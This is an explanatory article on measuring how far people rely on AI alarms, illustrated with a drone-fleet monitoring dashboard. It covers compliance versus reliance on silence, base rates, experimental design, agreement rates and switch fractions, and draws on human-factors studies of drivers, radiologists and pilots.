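# Measuring how far people rely on AI alarms: agreement rate, self-report and gaze

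## What it means to rely on an AI alarm

An AI alarm is a message from an AI system that an event needing attention may be present. *Reliance* is the degree to which the person receiving the message lets the AI's output determine their response. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts automated warnings among the tools that can support an overseer. An overseer who simply does whatever the warnings indicate will repeat their errors.

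*Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026) models the kind of dashboard a person might use to supervise four delivery drones from one screen. Each drone has eight readings, including battery level, speed and rotor function, so 32 values can change while the user is looking at one of them. The interface highlights a reading to alert the user to a possible problem, so the highlight works as an alarm. An extended version could add a video feed from each drone and an AI that monitors all the feeds and readings. If the AI displays an alarm for a possible rotor fault on drone 3, the user can accept it and order the drone to land, check it first against the video and the telemetry (the readings that the drone sends back), or ignore it. Inspecting the underlying evidence before accepting or rejecting an alarm is called *verification*.

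### Hits, misses and the base rate

Judging whether the AI is right requires the *ground truth*, the correct answer for each event. An experimenter who scripts the faults knows it, but a drone company often doesn't in ordinary operations.

A *hit* is an alarm during a real fault, and a *miss* is silence during a real fault. A *false alarm* is an alarm when nothing is wrong, and a *correct silence* is silence when nothing is wrong. Counting silences takes a convention, because silence has no natural beginning or end. Let one event be one drone during one minute. A shift of a little over four hours then contains 1,000 events, and an invented but plausible shift might go like this:

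| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 18 hits | 49 false alarms | 67 |
| **Silence** | 2 misses | 931 correct silences | 933 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of events in which a fault is present, here 2%. The AI sounds an alarm for 90% of the faults and 5% of the healthy minutes, so its output is right in 949 cases out of 1,000. But only 18 of its 67 alarms are true. That share, 27%, is the *positive predictive value*. The *negative predictive value* is the share of silences that are correct, here 99.8%.

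Most of the trouble comes from the base rate. If the same AI monitored a worn-out fleet with faults in 200 minutes out of 1,000, it would produce 180 hits and 40 false alarms, so 82% of its alarms would be true. The phrase "false alarm rate" is also ambiguous. Some writers use it to mean the share of healthy events that set off an alarm (5% in the first shift), and others the share of alarms that are false (73% in the same shift).

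Designers set the alarm's threshold, which is how much evidence the AI needs before it sounds the alarm. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) explain in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that a low threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. Designers typically set it low because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. When the events are rare, keeping misses down means accepting a great many false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some air traffic control systems, well over half of alarms may be false.

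### Compliance and reliance on silence

An AI alarm gives the user information when it is silent as well as when it sounds. Building on this idea, the human factors researcher Joachim Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that users' trust in a warning system may have two dimensions. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), he treated them as two forms of response. *Compliance* is acting as the alarm indicates when it sounds, and *reliance* is taking no action or precaution because no alarm has sounded.

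In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) describe the two responses for a pilot who flies a simulated drone with an alarm for system faults. A pilot who relies on the silence assumes that the alarm will sound whenever a gauge goes out of range, so he or she has no need to check the gauges until then and can give all remaining attention to other tasks. A compliant pilot drops those tasks and turns to the gauges as soon as the alarm sounds.

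That account defines compliance by where the user's attention goes. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, use a stricter definition: the user responds to the alarm, appears to agree with it, and takes the action it specifies. In the case of drone 3, a user who turns to the video at once has complied under the first definition, but complies under the second only by ordering the drone to land. Before comparing compliance figures from two studies, a reader therefore needs to know which action each study counted.

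It makes sense for compliance to follow the positive predictive value and for reliance on silence to follow the negative predictive value. In the example shift, about one in four alarms is true, so the user has good reason to doubt any single alarm but very little reason to worry about a drone during any single quiet minute. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms, which are a reason to comply less, and fewer misses, which are a reason to rely more on silence. The same user can therefore have good reasons to comply rarely and to rely on silence almost completely, and a single figure for "how much this person relies on the AI" would hide that difference.

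In alarm research, "reliance" often has Meyer's narrow sense, which is how people respond when the alarm is silent. Research on AI advice uses the word much more broadly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of that research, uses it for people's observable tendency to adopt an AI's help in a task or decision. The sentence "false alarms reduced compliance but left reliance unchanged" would therefore be clear to an alarm researcher but seem close to a contradiction to someone who studies AI advice and counts following an alarm as reliance. Wickens and Colcombe avoid the ambiguity by using "dependence" as the umbrella term, but this never became standard. It is simplest to keep *reliance* for the broad sense and write *reliance on silence* for Meyer's. When an older paper says only "reliance", it helps to check whether the alarm was sounding or silent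 when the researchers recorded the behaviour.

### Trust is an attitude

Meyer's 2001 paper grouped compliance and reliance on silence under trust. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) argue for distinguishing trust from reliance. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Following the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. A user may trust a system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence can also affect whether trust leads to reliance.

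A user can also rely on an alarm without trusting it. Suppose the rotor alarm has been false six times since the start of the shift, and the user no longer believes it. It sounds a seventh time, for drone 2, just as drone 4 is drifting towards a no-fly zone. Checking drone 2 would take ten seconds that the user does not have, but landing it takes one click, so the user lands it. Asked afterwards, the user would honestly report low trust in the alarm, even though the AI's output entirely determined what the user did.

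Drnec and colleagues point to documented cases in which people reported high trust but chose to work manually, and others in which people reported low trust but used a poor system anyway, particularly under a high workload. They conclude that a trust level does not predict what a user will do, and they favour terms that refer only to observable behaviour. That seems right for measuring reliance, but whoever has to fix the problem also needs to know why the user clicked, which behaviour alone doesn't show. A user who lands drone 2 out of misplaced confidence may need better information about the alarm's errors. The harried user in the example already knows about the errors and needs fewer drones or fewer false alarms.

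### When reliance is appropriate

How much it makes sense to rely on an alarm depends partly on how good the alarm is. Researchers therefore ask whether reliance is *appropriate*, and they have two rather different ideas of what that means.

The more common idea of reliance is based on outcomes. *Over-reliance* is accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, which is the core of the usual definition as given in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking. *Under-reliance* is rejecting output that is correct. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output, case by case. Gaube and colleagues apply the same idea to oversight, where the overseer should intervene on errors and leave a well-functioning AI alone.

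Outcome-based definitions come in stricter and looser versions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a wrong answer as over-reliance only if the user's own first answer was right and the user then switched to the AI's wrong one. When the user and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or just happened to think the same. For example, if a user had already noticed what looked like a wobble in drone 3's video and then accepted a false rotor alarm, the mistaken landing may have been the user's own error. Looser versions compare overall rates. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) reports that researchers have no agreed acceptance rate to treat as the norm, and that one option is to call reliance excessive when users accept suggestions more often than the system is accurate. For alarms, the result depends on which accuracy figure is used. The AI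 in the example shift is right 95% of the time overall but in only 27% of its alarms, so accepting 80% of the alarms is excessive by the second figure but not by the first.

The other idea of appropriate reliance concerns whether users check the AI's suggestions. *RelEYEance* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a gaze-based model of reliance on AI alarms in drone monitoring, describes appropriate reliance as a suitable trade-off between deciding fast and verifying what the AI suggests. It argues that assessing only outcomes can overlook whether users verified anything. Drnec and colleagues similarly define over-compliance as accepting every suggestion without confirming that it is valid. Some work combines the two ideas. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) includes instructions for a language model that identifies incidents of over-reliance,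 and the signs listed include both too little verification and failure to question outputs that later proved wrong.

On many acts the two kinds of definition agree. On others they do not:

| What the user does | By outcome | By checking |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a true alarm unchecked | Appropriate | Over-reliance, if the situation called for a check |
| Accepts a true alarm after a short, sufficient check | Appropriate | Appropriate |
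| Accepts a true alarm after checking for so long that the alarm saved nothing | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| Accepts a false alarm unchecked | Over-reliance | Over-reliance, if the situation called for a check |
| Accepts a false alarm after a sufficient check, having misread the video | Over-reliance | Adequate checking, wrong judgement |

Judging reliance by the outcome of a single alarm partly rewards luck. If drone 3's rotor really is failing and the user orders a landing within a second, without looking at the video, the outcome is correct. But the same user might well have landed the drone if the alarm had been false, as 49 of the 67 alarms in that shift were. Luck matters less over a whole shift, because the user also accepts false alarms. It takes longer to even out when the alarm is very accurate. If 99 in 100 alarms are true, only the user's response to the one false alarm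 can show over-reliance.

Checking-based definitions also have a weakness, because someone has to decide how much checking is enough. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, sets the outcome-based definition beside a duty to verify in proportion to the task and the tool. That duty is a sensible standard for drones too, and it can justify not checking at all. If an unnecessary landing takes five minutes and a failed rotor could drop a drone into a street, it is sensible to land before checking, even when most alarms are false. An outcome-based score would still record over-reliance at every false alarm, as would a checking-based score with a fixed minimum of checking. Judging the user therefore also requires knowing how much harm each kind of error does and how much effort checking takes.

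The same issue is more serious with silence. Judged by outcome, a user who does nothing during a miss has relied too much on the silence. Drnec and colleagues instead describe over-reliance on silence as taking the absence of an alarm as proof that all is well and no longer watching for a significant time. The example shift has two misses among 933 silences, so outcomes give almost no evidence of over-reliance. Checking whether the user still scans the drones between alarms gives far better evidence.

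### Three questions about one decision

Researchers commonly measure reliance in three ways. The *agreement rate* is the share of a user's final decisions that match the AI's output. *Self-reported reliance* is the user's own rating of how much they believe they relied on the AI, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. *Gaze measures* use an eye tracker to record what the user looked at, for instance whether they looked at the video of drone 3 before ordering it to land.

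## Designing a task in which reliance can be seen

All three measures depend on the user's task. Blind acceptance and careful checking lead to the same decisions whenever the AI is right, so the experimenter has to plan the AI's errors and know exactly when they occur.

### Ground truth and both kinds of error

Experimenters can be surest of the ground truth when they create the faults themselves. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, edited images of cancers into mammograms that contained none. The truth is harder to establish with real cases. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs, and counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 experts who had labelled the image reported it. Those experts agreed only weakly,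 so some answers scored as mistakes may have been correct.

The AI should make both kinds of error, because false alarms test compliance and misses test reliance on silence. Suppose a user watches 200 windows, each showing one drone for 20 seconds, and 20 of them contain a real fault. The AI detects 18 of the faults and raises 18 false alarms in the 180 safe windows:

| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
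|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 18 hits | 18 false alarms | 36 |
| **Silence** | 2 misses | 162 correct silences | 164 |
| **Total** | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The AI is right in 180 of 200 windows (90%), but only half of its alarms are true. An AI that never sounded an alarm would also be 90% accurate. This gap between accuracy and the share of true alarms is realistic. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, 7% of the possible findings were present, and the AI was 94% accurate, but only 52% of its flags were correct.

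### How many errors are enough

Eighteen false alarms give a rough estimate of how often one user accepts them. If the user accepts 9 of the 18, the observed rate is 50%, and the exact 95% binomial interval runs from 26% to 74%.

Two faults missed by the alarm are too few to estimate with any useful precision how often a user overlooks such faults. If the user does nothing about either, the observed rate is 100%. But someone who overlooks only 16% of such faults would still overlook both about 2.5% of the time (0.158 × 0.158 = 0.025), so the 95% interval runs from 16% to 100%. The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero here, which wrongly suggests that the estimate is exact.

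The next table shows the interval for a user who overlooks half of the faults that the AI misses, and how long it would take to collect that many misses at two per 200 windows:

| Misses per user | 95% interval | Windows needed | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% to 99% | 200 | 1.1 hours |
| 10 | 19% to 81% | 1,000 | 5.6 hours |
| 20 | 27% to 73% | 2,000 | 11 hours |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 10,000 | 56 hours |

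Kunar had each participant view 1,000 mammograms per condition. Of these, 100 contained a cancer, and only 20 of those cancers had no mark anywhere on the image.

Most researchers pool their participants instead. Thirty users with two misses each provide 60 responses, which is enough to estimate a rough group average but not to draw conclusions about any one user. These responses also carry less information than 60 independent ones would, because a careless user is likely to overlook both faults. If everyone sees the same two misses, the result may depend on how visible those faults are, so the experimenter should vary which faults the AI misses between users.

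Pooling doesn't always solve the problem. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) used a real AI that judged whether two photographs showed the same person, and kept its true accuracy of 92.5%. Each block of 40 pairs therefore contained only three wrong outputs. Even with about 80 participants in each experiment, the researchers suspected they had too few errors to settle some of their comparisons.

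The experimenter can also make faults more common. If 100 of the 200 windows contained faults, the same AI would miss 10 of them, but a much larger share of its alarms would be true (90%), as with the worn-out fleet. That share strongly affects whether people respond. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey gave five groups the same detector at different base rates, so that between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true. Participants responded to more than 90% of alarms when at least 70% were true, and to far fewer when half or less were.

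The AI could instead detect only 10 of the 20 faults and raise 10 false alarms. Its accuracy stays at 90%, half of its alarms are still true, and there are 10 misses. This is probably the better compromise for studying silence, but one silence in 18 is now a miss, compared with one in 82 before. Users who notice have good reason to rely on silence less. Getting many misses while keeping silence highly trustworthy requires a very long experiment.

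### The unaided baseline

The experimenter also needs to know how well each user does without the AI, because a user who accepts a true rotor alarm may already have seen the wobble. This baseline also affects how much reliance is sensible. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) calculated this effect in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, using *sensitivity* (d′), which is how well a person or machine can tell faults from non-faults, regardless of how readily they report one. If the person and the AI both have a sensitivity of 1, their best combined sensitivity is about 1.3. If the AI has a sensitivity of 2 and the person 1, the best is 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing and can easily make things worse by overruling the AI.

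Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, measured the baseline directly. Eighty students judged whether simulated products were faulty, first in a block of 60 trials without the AI and later in 200 trials with it. The researchers then compared each student's *criterion*, c, which is how much evidence a person needs before reporting a fault:

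c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of faults that the person reports, F is the share of safe cases that the person wrongly reports as faults, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Compliance is how far c drops when the alarm sounds, and reliance on silence is how far c rises when the alarm is silent.

For example, a user who works alone and reports 80% of faults and 20% of safe windows has a criterion (c) of 0. When the alarm sounds, the user reports 95% of faults and 50% of safe windows, so c falls to −0.82 and the compliance score is 0.82. When the alarm is silent, the user reports 60% of faults and 10% of safe windows, so c rises to 0.51 and the score for reliance on silence is 0.51.

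This method takes the user's own ability into account, but the AI has to make many errors. With two misses, the user can only report 0%, 50% or 100% of the missed faults, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. Half of the products in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment were faulty, which gave about 10 misses with the better of their two AIs and 30 with the worse one. But all the students did the unaided block first, so practice could explain some of the change. It is safer to have half of the users do the unaided block second, or to alternate short blocks with and without the AI.

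### Evidence, incentives and the display

Users also need a way to check an alarm. Wiczorek and Manzey deliberately gave their participants none, so participants could only respond based on how likely the alarm was to be right. A task like that can measure compliance but not verification. But if the evidence is always in view and takes no effort to read, almost everyone will check it.

Checking takes time that the user could spend on something else. The student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while they watched a separate display for aircraft on a collision course. They had to look away from the cursor to see the traffic, so tracking error measured how much monitoring interfered with tracking. In the drone task, the user might have to open a video and watch it for five seconds while other deliveries wait. The video should normally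 be clear enough to show whether the alarm is correct, because otherwise users who check may accept as many false alarms as users who don't.

Incentives determine what each error costs the user. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true. Landing without checking is better than ignoring the alarm when

p × (cost of ignoring a real fault) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless landing).

In the 200-window task p is 0.5, so if the two errors carry the same penalty, landing every time and never landing are equally good. If the penalty for ignoring a real fault is ten times the penalty for landing when there is no fault, landing is better whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. The experimenter should choose these penalties deliberately and tell the user what they are.

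People don't necessarily follow the best policy even when a bonus rewards it. Wiczorek and Manzey paid a bonus based on points, and participants gained two points for a correct response to the monitoring task and lost two for a wrong one. When only 10% or 30% of alarms were true, participants would have scored best by ignoring them all, but they responded to a share of alarms roughly equal to the share they believed to be true.

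Gaze measures require the alarm and the evidence to be in different places. Kunar marked suspicious areas with red boxes on the mammogram, so an eye tracker could not have told a look at the mark from a look at the tissue inside it. A drone dashboard that highlights the faulty reading has the same problem. In Wickens and Colcombe's task, the traffic display began 6 degrees of visual angle from the centre of the tracking task and extended to 11 degrees. A degree is about a centimetre on a screen 57 centimetres away. Their visual alarm lit up the whole border of the traffic display, and pilots could easily see it while looking at the tracking cursor. A user may therefore notice an alarm without ever looking directly at it.

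### Sequential and concurrent protocols

In a *sequential protocol*, the user answers first, then sees the AI's output and may revise the answer. In a *concurrent protocol*, the user sees the AI's output from the start. Research on AI advice mostly uses the sequential protocol, which 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is a typical example. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, to make sure they had read the explanation. Finally, they predicted again and rated their confidence again. A change in confidence can show that the AI influenced a participant even when the answer stays the same.

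This protocol's main advantage is that it shows when users change their minds. If a user reports no fault, sees the alarm and then orders a landing, the alarm very probably changed the user's mind. The first answer also provides a benchmark. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares users' results with the best results they could have achieved by combining their own predictions with the AI's.

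But asking for a first answer can change how people use the AI. Fogliato and colleagues had 11 radiologists see the AI's flags from the start (the concurrent group) and 8 give a first answer before seeing them (the sequential group). The concurrent group reported 71% of the findings that the AI flagged, against 65% for the sequential group, though with so few radiologists the difference is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The sequential group changed 70 of its 10,560 answers, or 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. A researcher who saw only those revisions might conclude that radiologists barely use the AI, which may be untrue of radiologists who see its flags from the start.

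People don't always stick to their first answer so firmly. The participants in Kokje and colleagues' study, who were not experts, switched answers 44% of the time when the AI contradicted them. The tasks were too different to show whether expertise explains the gap.

The first answer, given before the AI's marks appear, may not be a true baseline. Kunar describes eye-movement research by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people searched less of an image when they knew the AI's marks would follow than when they had no AI. Even before seeing its output, they may have been relying on the AI to catch what they missed.

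The sequential protocol often makes no sense for urgent alarms. A rotor alarm is meant to draw the user's attention to drone 3, which the user may not have looked at for a minute, so the user has no first answer to revise. An experimenter could pause the simulation every 20 seconds and ask for one, but the user would then have to inspect every window, which someone relying on the AI's silence would not do. The concurrent protocol is much closer to real monitoring, but it doesn't show what the user would have done without the AI. The concurrent radiologists reported 71% of flagged findings, but they would have reported some of those anyway.

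### Estimating what the user would have done

Control trials without the AI can substitute for a first answer. Kokje and colleagues prepared three versions of one experiment, so that each pair of faces appeared without AI for some participants, with concurrent advice for others, and with advice after a first answer for the rest. Suppose users order a landing in 40% of the windows with a false alarm, but in only 10% of the same windows without the AI. The alarm then accounts for about 30 percentage points of the landings. Likewise, for faults the AI misses, if users catch 80% without the AI and 50% when it is present but silent, the silence has lowered their detection rate by 30 percentage points. These averages don't show which decisions the AI changed.

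The experimenter can also decide at random when the AI is wrong. A real AI often fails on difficult cases, and people tend to fail on them too. If a shadow on the rotor sets off a false alarm, the user may land the drone because the same shadow looks like a crack. Random errors break this link, because the AI is wrong as often in easy windows as in hard ones. Some errors look absurd, though. Users can easily reject a rotor alarm when the video shows a healthy rotor, so they may appear less reliant than they would be with a real AI.

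Fogliato and colleagues studied a real AI without scripting its errors. The AI flagged a finding only if its confidence was at least 60%, so findings just above and just below that threshold should be nearly alike, apart from the flag. Radiologists in the concurrent group were 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding just above the threshold than one just below it. In the sequential group, the difference was 11 points. Since the sequential group revised so few answers, much of its 11-point difference was probably not caused by the flag. The 13-point gap between the groups is therefore a safer estimate of how much more the flag influenced people who saw it from the start.

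### What can make the results unrealistic

The most common problem is that faults occur far too often. About half of the aircraft in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments were on a collision course, which they acknowledge is well above the real rate. In breast screening, by comparison, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital. With these included, about 1% of the hospital's cases contained a cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half contained a cancer, they missed 12%. One possible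 reason, based on eye tracking in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, is that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare.

An experiment full of faults will therefore probably underestimate how much people rely on the AI's silence. Users will scan more between alarms, catch more of the faults that the AI misses and report more faults that don't exist. Running a second group with fewer faults would show how large the effect is.

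The radiologists in the laboratory also knew that they were in a study. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the difference, because they would expect people to try harder when the patients seem real. Still, people who know that a camera is recording their eyes may check more than usual. If so, checking will probably decline over time, or be more frequent in announced sessions than in the logs of ordinary work. Covertly inserted test cases can reduce this problem and give the experimenter a known ground truth in real operations. With drones, the system would have to intercept any landing order given in response to a fake fault.

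Feedback can also change reliance. Among the students who used the better AI, Wiczorek and Meyer found an average compliance score of 1.1 with feedback after every decision and 0.8 without it. The scores for reliance on silence were 1.2 and 0.6. Operators seldom get feedback this quickly. Learning can appear as a gradual drift in acceptance or checking, or as a sudden change after an obvious error, so it helps to plot results in time order. Wiczorek and Manzey gave participants 100 practice events with feedback, then analysed only the second of two 13-minute blocks, by which time behaviour should have settled. But practice can have side effects. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets later but also made them report more targets that weren't there.

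Most experiments use novices instead of trained operators. Novices usually have lower unaided sensitivity, take longer to check and keep improving during the session. Relying heavily on the AI may be sensible for them but harmful for an operator who is better than the AI, so novices' acceptance rates don't directly carry over to operators. Including even a small group of trained operators would help show how far the results apply.

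A simulated AI may make errors that no real system would make, and the unaided baseline can reveal this. People working alone usually do worse in the windows that a real AI gets wrong than in those it gets right. If they do equally well in both kinds of window for the simulated AI, its errors are unrelated to difficulty, and users will probably find them easier to catch than real ones.

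## Computing agreement and separating it from coincidence

An agreement rate for the drone task counts how often people land the drone when there is an alarm and leave it in the air when there isn't. Raees and Papangelis found this measure in 8 of the 22 studies they reviewed, usually called *agreement fraction*. They point out that it doesn't account for whether the AI was right. With alarms, it also combines two very different behaviors, acting on a warning and doing nothing.

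Keeping four counts instead of one solves both problems. The 200-window task has 18 true alarms, 18 false alarms, 162 correct silences and 2 missed faults. Suppose three people do it:

- User A follows the AI every time.
- User B accepts all the true alarms, rejects 15 of the 18 false ones, and never acts when the AI is silent.
- User C ignores the AI, judges from the video alone, and is right in 95% of windows of every kind.

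User C's counts in the table are averages, so they aren't whole numbers. The *compliance rate* is the share of alarms the user accepts.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms accepted (of 18) | 18 | 18 | 17.1 |
| False alarms accepted (of 18) | 18 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Correct silences followed (of 162) | 162 | 162 | 153.9 |
| Missed faults left in the air (of 2) | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| **Agreement rate** | 100% | 92.5% | 86% |
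| **Accuracy** | 90% | 97.5% | 95% |
| **Compliance rate** | 100% | 58% | 50% |

User A has the highest agreement and the lowest accuracy. All three users have high agreement rates, mainly because the AI gives no alarm in 82% of the windows, and the drone rarely needs landing in those windows. Someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to act on each alarm, and did nothing otherwise, would still agree with the AI in about 91% of windows.

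The compliance rate separates user A from the others much more clearly, but it hardly separates user B from user C, even though user B acts only when an alarm sounds and user C ignores alarms entirely. A perfect user would also have a compliance rate of 50%, by accepting the 18 true alarms and rejecting the 18 false ones. So when compliance is close to the positive predictive value, the user may be checking every alarm carefully or ignoring them all.

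User B overlooks both of the faults that the AI misses, while user C nearly always catches them. With only two such faults per person, though, this comparison can distinguish groups but not individuals. A block of trials with the AI switched off is more practical, because user C will make the same decisions as before and user B probably won't.

### How much agreement to expect by chance

In a two-choice task, a user and an AI can agree by both being right or by both being wrong. Let p_AI be the probability that the AI is right, and p_user the probability that the user would be right alone. If their errors are independent, a user who ignores the AI will agree with it at this rate:

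expected agreement = p_AI × p_user + (1 − p_AI) × (1 − p_user)

For user C this is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86, which is the 86% in the table. If user B is also 95% accurate alone, only 6.5 of user B's 92.5 percentage points are above what coincidence would produce. (With more than two options the second term is smaller, because two wrong answers can differ.)

The weak point is the assumption that the user and the AI make errors independently. User C makes 10 errors in 200 windows. If a shadow on the rotor causes both the user and the AI to make errors, those 10 errors may all fall among the 20 windows that the AI gets wrong. User C would then agree with the AI in 180 windows where both are right and 10 where both are wrong, for an agreement rate of 95%. If none of the errors coincide, the rate is 85%. A user who ignores the AI can therefore have a higher agreement rate than user B,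 who relies on it heavily.

Control trials without the AI give a safer estimate, because the experimenter can count how often people's decisions match the output the AI would have given. The formula is still useful as a rough guide for judging a published result that reports only agreement and accuracy.

### Drivers who ignored a warning

Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, included the necessary comparison. They asked 48 licensed drivers to watch dashcam clips lasting one to five seconds and press a key as soon as they saw a hazard. Half of the clips contained one. Each driver watched 200 clips without warnings and 200 with a warning system that sounded three short beeps in half of them. In clips with a hazard, any beeps began just as it appeared. The warning system was right in 80% of clips for one group of drivers and in 50% for the other.

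The beeps had no detectable effect on how fast or how accurately drivers in either group spotted hazards. The Bayes factors were about 19 for accuracy and 12 for speed, meaning the data were that many times more likely if the beeps had no effect than if they had one.

Agreement rates would have made it look as if drivers sensibly relied more on the better system, even if they had ignored the beeps from both. The drivers were about 93% accurate. A driver with that accuracy who ignored the beeps would agree with the better system in 0.80 × 0.93 + 0.20 × 0.07 = 76% of clips, and with the worse one in 50%. This 26-point difference would come entirely from the systems' accuracy.

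The worse system beeped as often in safe clips as in hazardous ones, so its beeps carried no information and ignoring them was the right policy. The better system could have helped a little, but Song and Wolfe acknowledge that the drivers were already too accurate to improve much, and that distracted or tired drivers might benefit more.

### False alarms and compliance

In an earlier experiment by Song and Wolfe, drivers did use the beeps. The system sometimes missed a hazard, but it never raised a false alarm because every clip contained a hazard. Drivers located the hazard sooner when they heard the beeps. On average, they responded 289 milliseconds after the hazard began if the beeps started with it, and 77 milliseconds after it began if the beeps started half a second earlier.

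Song and Wolfe think false alarms probably explain why drivers ignored the beeps in the later experiment, although hazards were also less common there. Much other research also links false alarms to ignored warnings. Wiczorek and Manzey, for example, found that people respond to far fewer alarms when half or more are false. Song and Wolfe also suggest that people may tolerate only so many false alarms per session before they stop listening. Drivers in some simulator studies had eight or fewer false alarms and still benefited from the warnings, whereas even the better system in the later experiment produced 20.

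A fixed limit of that kind seems unlikely, because Kunar's participants saw far more false alarms and still followed the AI. They were novices searching mammograms for cancers, with the AI's red boxes as a guide. In each condition, 225 healthy images had a box, and only 60 of the 305 boxes surrounded a cancer. In the second of two experiments, when the boxes appeared together with the image, participants missed 6% of the cancers inside a box and 29% of cancers overall. This implies that they missed at least 40% of those outside a box or in an image without one. Participants also reported more cancers in healthy images with a box than in healthy images without one.

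How much each group needed the AI may better explain the contrast. The drivers could easily see the hazards, and the beeps didn't tell them where to look. Kunar's participants had a difficult search, and the boxes gave them a place to start. If that is right, false alarms will reduce compliance most when users can manage well without the alarm. Researchers who want to predict compliance in a real control room should therefore match the difficulty of the real task as well as its false alarm rate.

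Kunar's experiments also show that participants can answer correctly even when they rely on a misplaced box. Participants reported only whether an image contained a cancer, not where it was. If the box surrounded healthy tissue and the cancer was elsewhere, a participant who believed the box would answer "cancer" and be credited with finding it. This may partly explain why participants missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place than when there was no box. Kunar recommends that future experiments ask for the location. The drone task has the same problem, because a user may believe a false rotor alarm and land a drone whose battery happens to be failing. Asking the user to give a reason for each landing would solve this.

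Neither of Kunar's experiments had a block without the AI. The difference between marked and unmarked cancers shows that the boxes affected what people found. But without an AI-free block for comparison, we can't tell how much of the difference came from boxes helping people find the marked cancers and how much from people searching less carefully for the rest. For an overseer, the first effect is a benefit and the second is the main danger of relying on the absence of an alarm.

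### Counting changes of mind

In a sequential protocol, researchers can look directly at the decisions that changed. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) did this in *Knowing About Knowing*, with 249 people who answered multiple-choice logic questions. The AI answered four of every six questions correctly. Participants' final answers matched the AI's 66.5% of the time, but when their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer only 45.3% of the time. If nobody abandoned an answer that already matched, these averages imply that roughly 39% of first answers agreed with the AI before participants saw its advice.

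The 45.3% is the *switch fraction*:

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements

He and colleagues also used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 to take account of who was right. *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases in which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases in which the user was right at first and the AI was wrong:

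relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where only the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where only the user was right

Suppose someone with the same unaided accuracy as user C does the 200-window task, this time giving a first answer and then seeing the AI's output. The first answer will disagree with the AI in about 28 windows. The AI is right in 9 of them and wrong in 19. The user switches in 6 of the 9 and in 5 of the 19:

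- The switch fraction is 11/28, or 39%.
- Relative AI reliance is 6/9, or 67%.
- Relative self-reliance is 14/19, or 74%.

Someone who switches at random provides a baseline for the last two figures. If they switch in 40% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, their relative AI reliance will be 40% and their relative self-reliance will be 60%. The two figures add up to 100% for anyone who can't tell good advice from bad. This user's figures add up to 140%, so the user has some ability to tell the difference.

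The user's fairly good judgement about when to switch to the AI's answer barely improves accuracy, which rises from 95% to 95.5%. Switching corrects 6 errors but introduces 5 new ones, because the user is more accurate than the AI and the AI is therefore wrong in about two-thirds of their disagreements.

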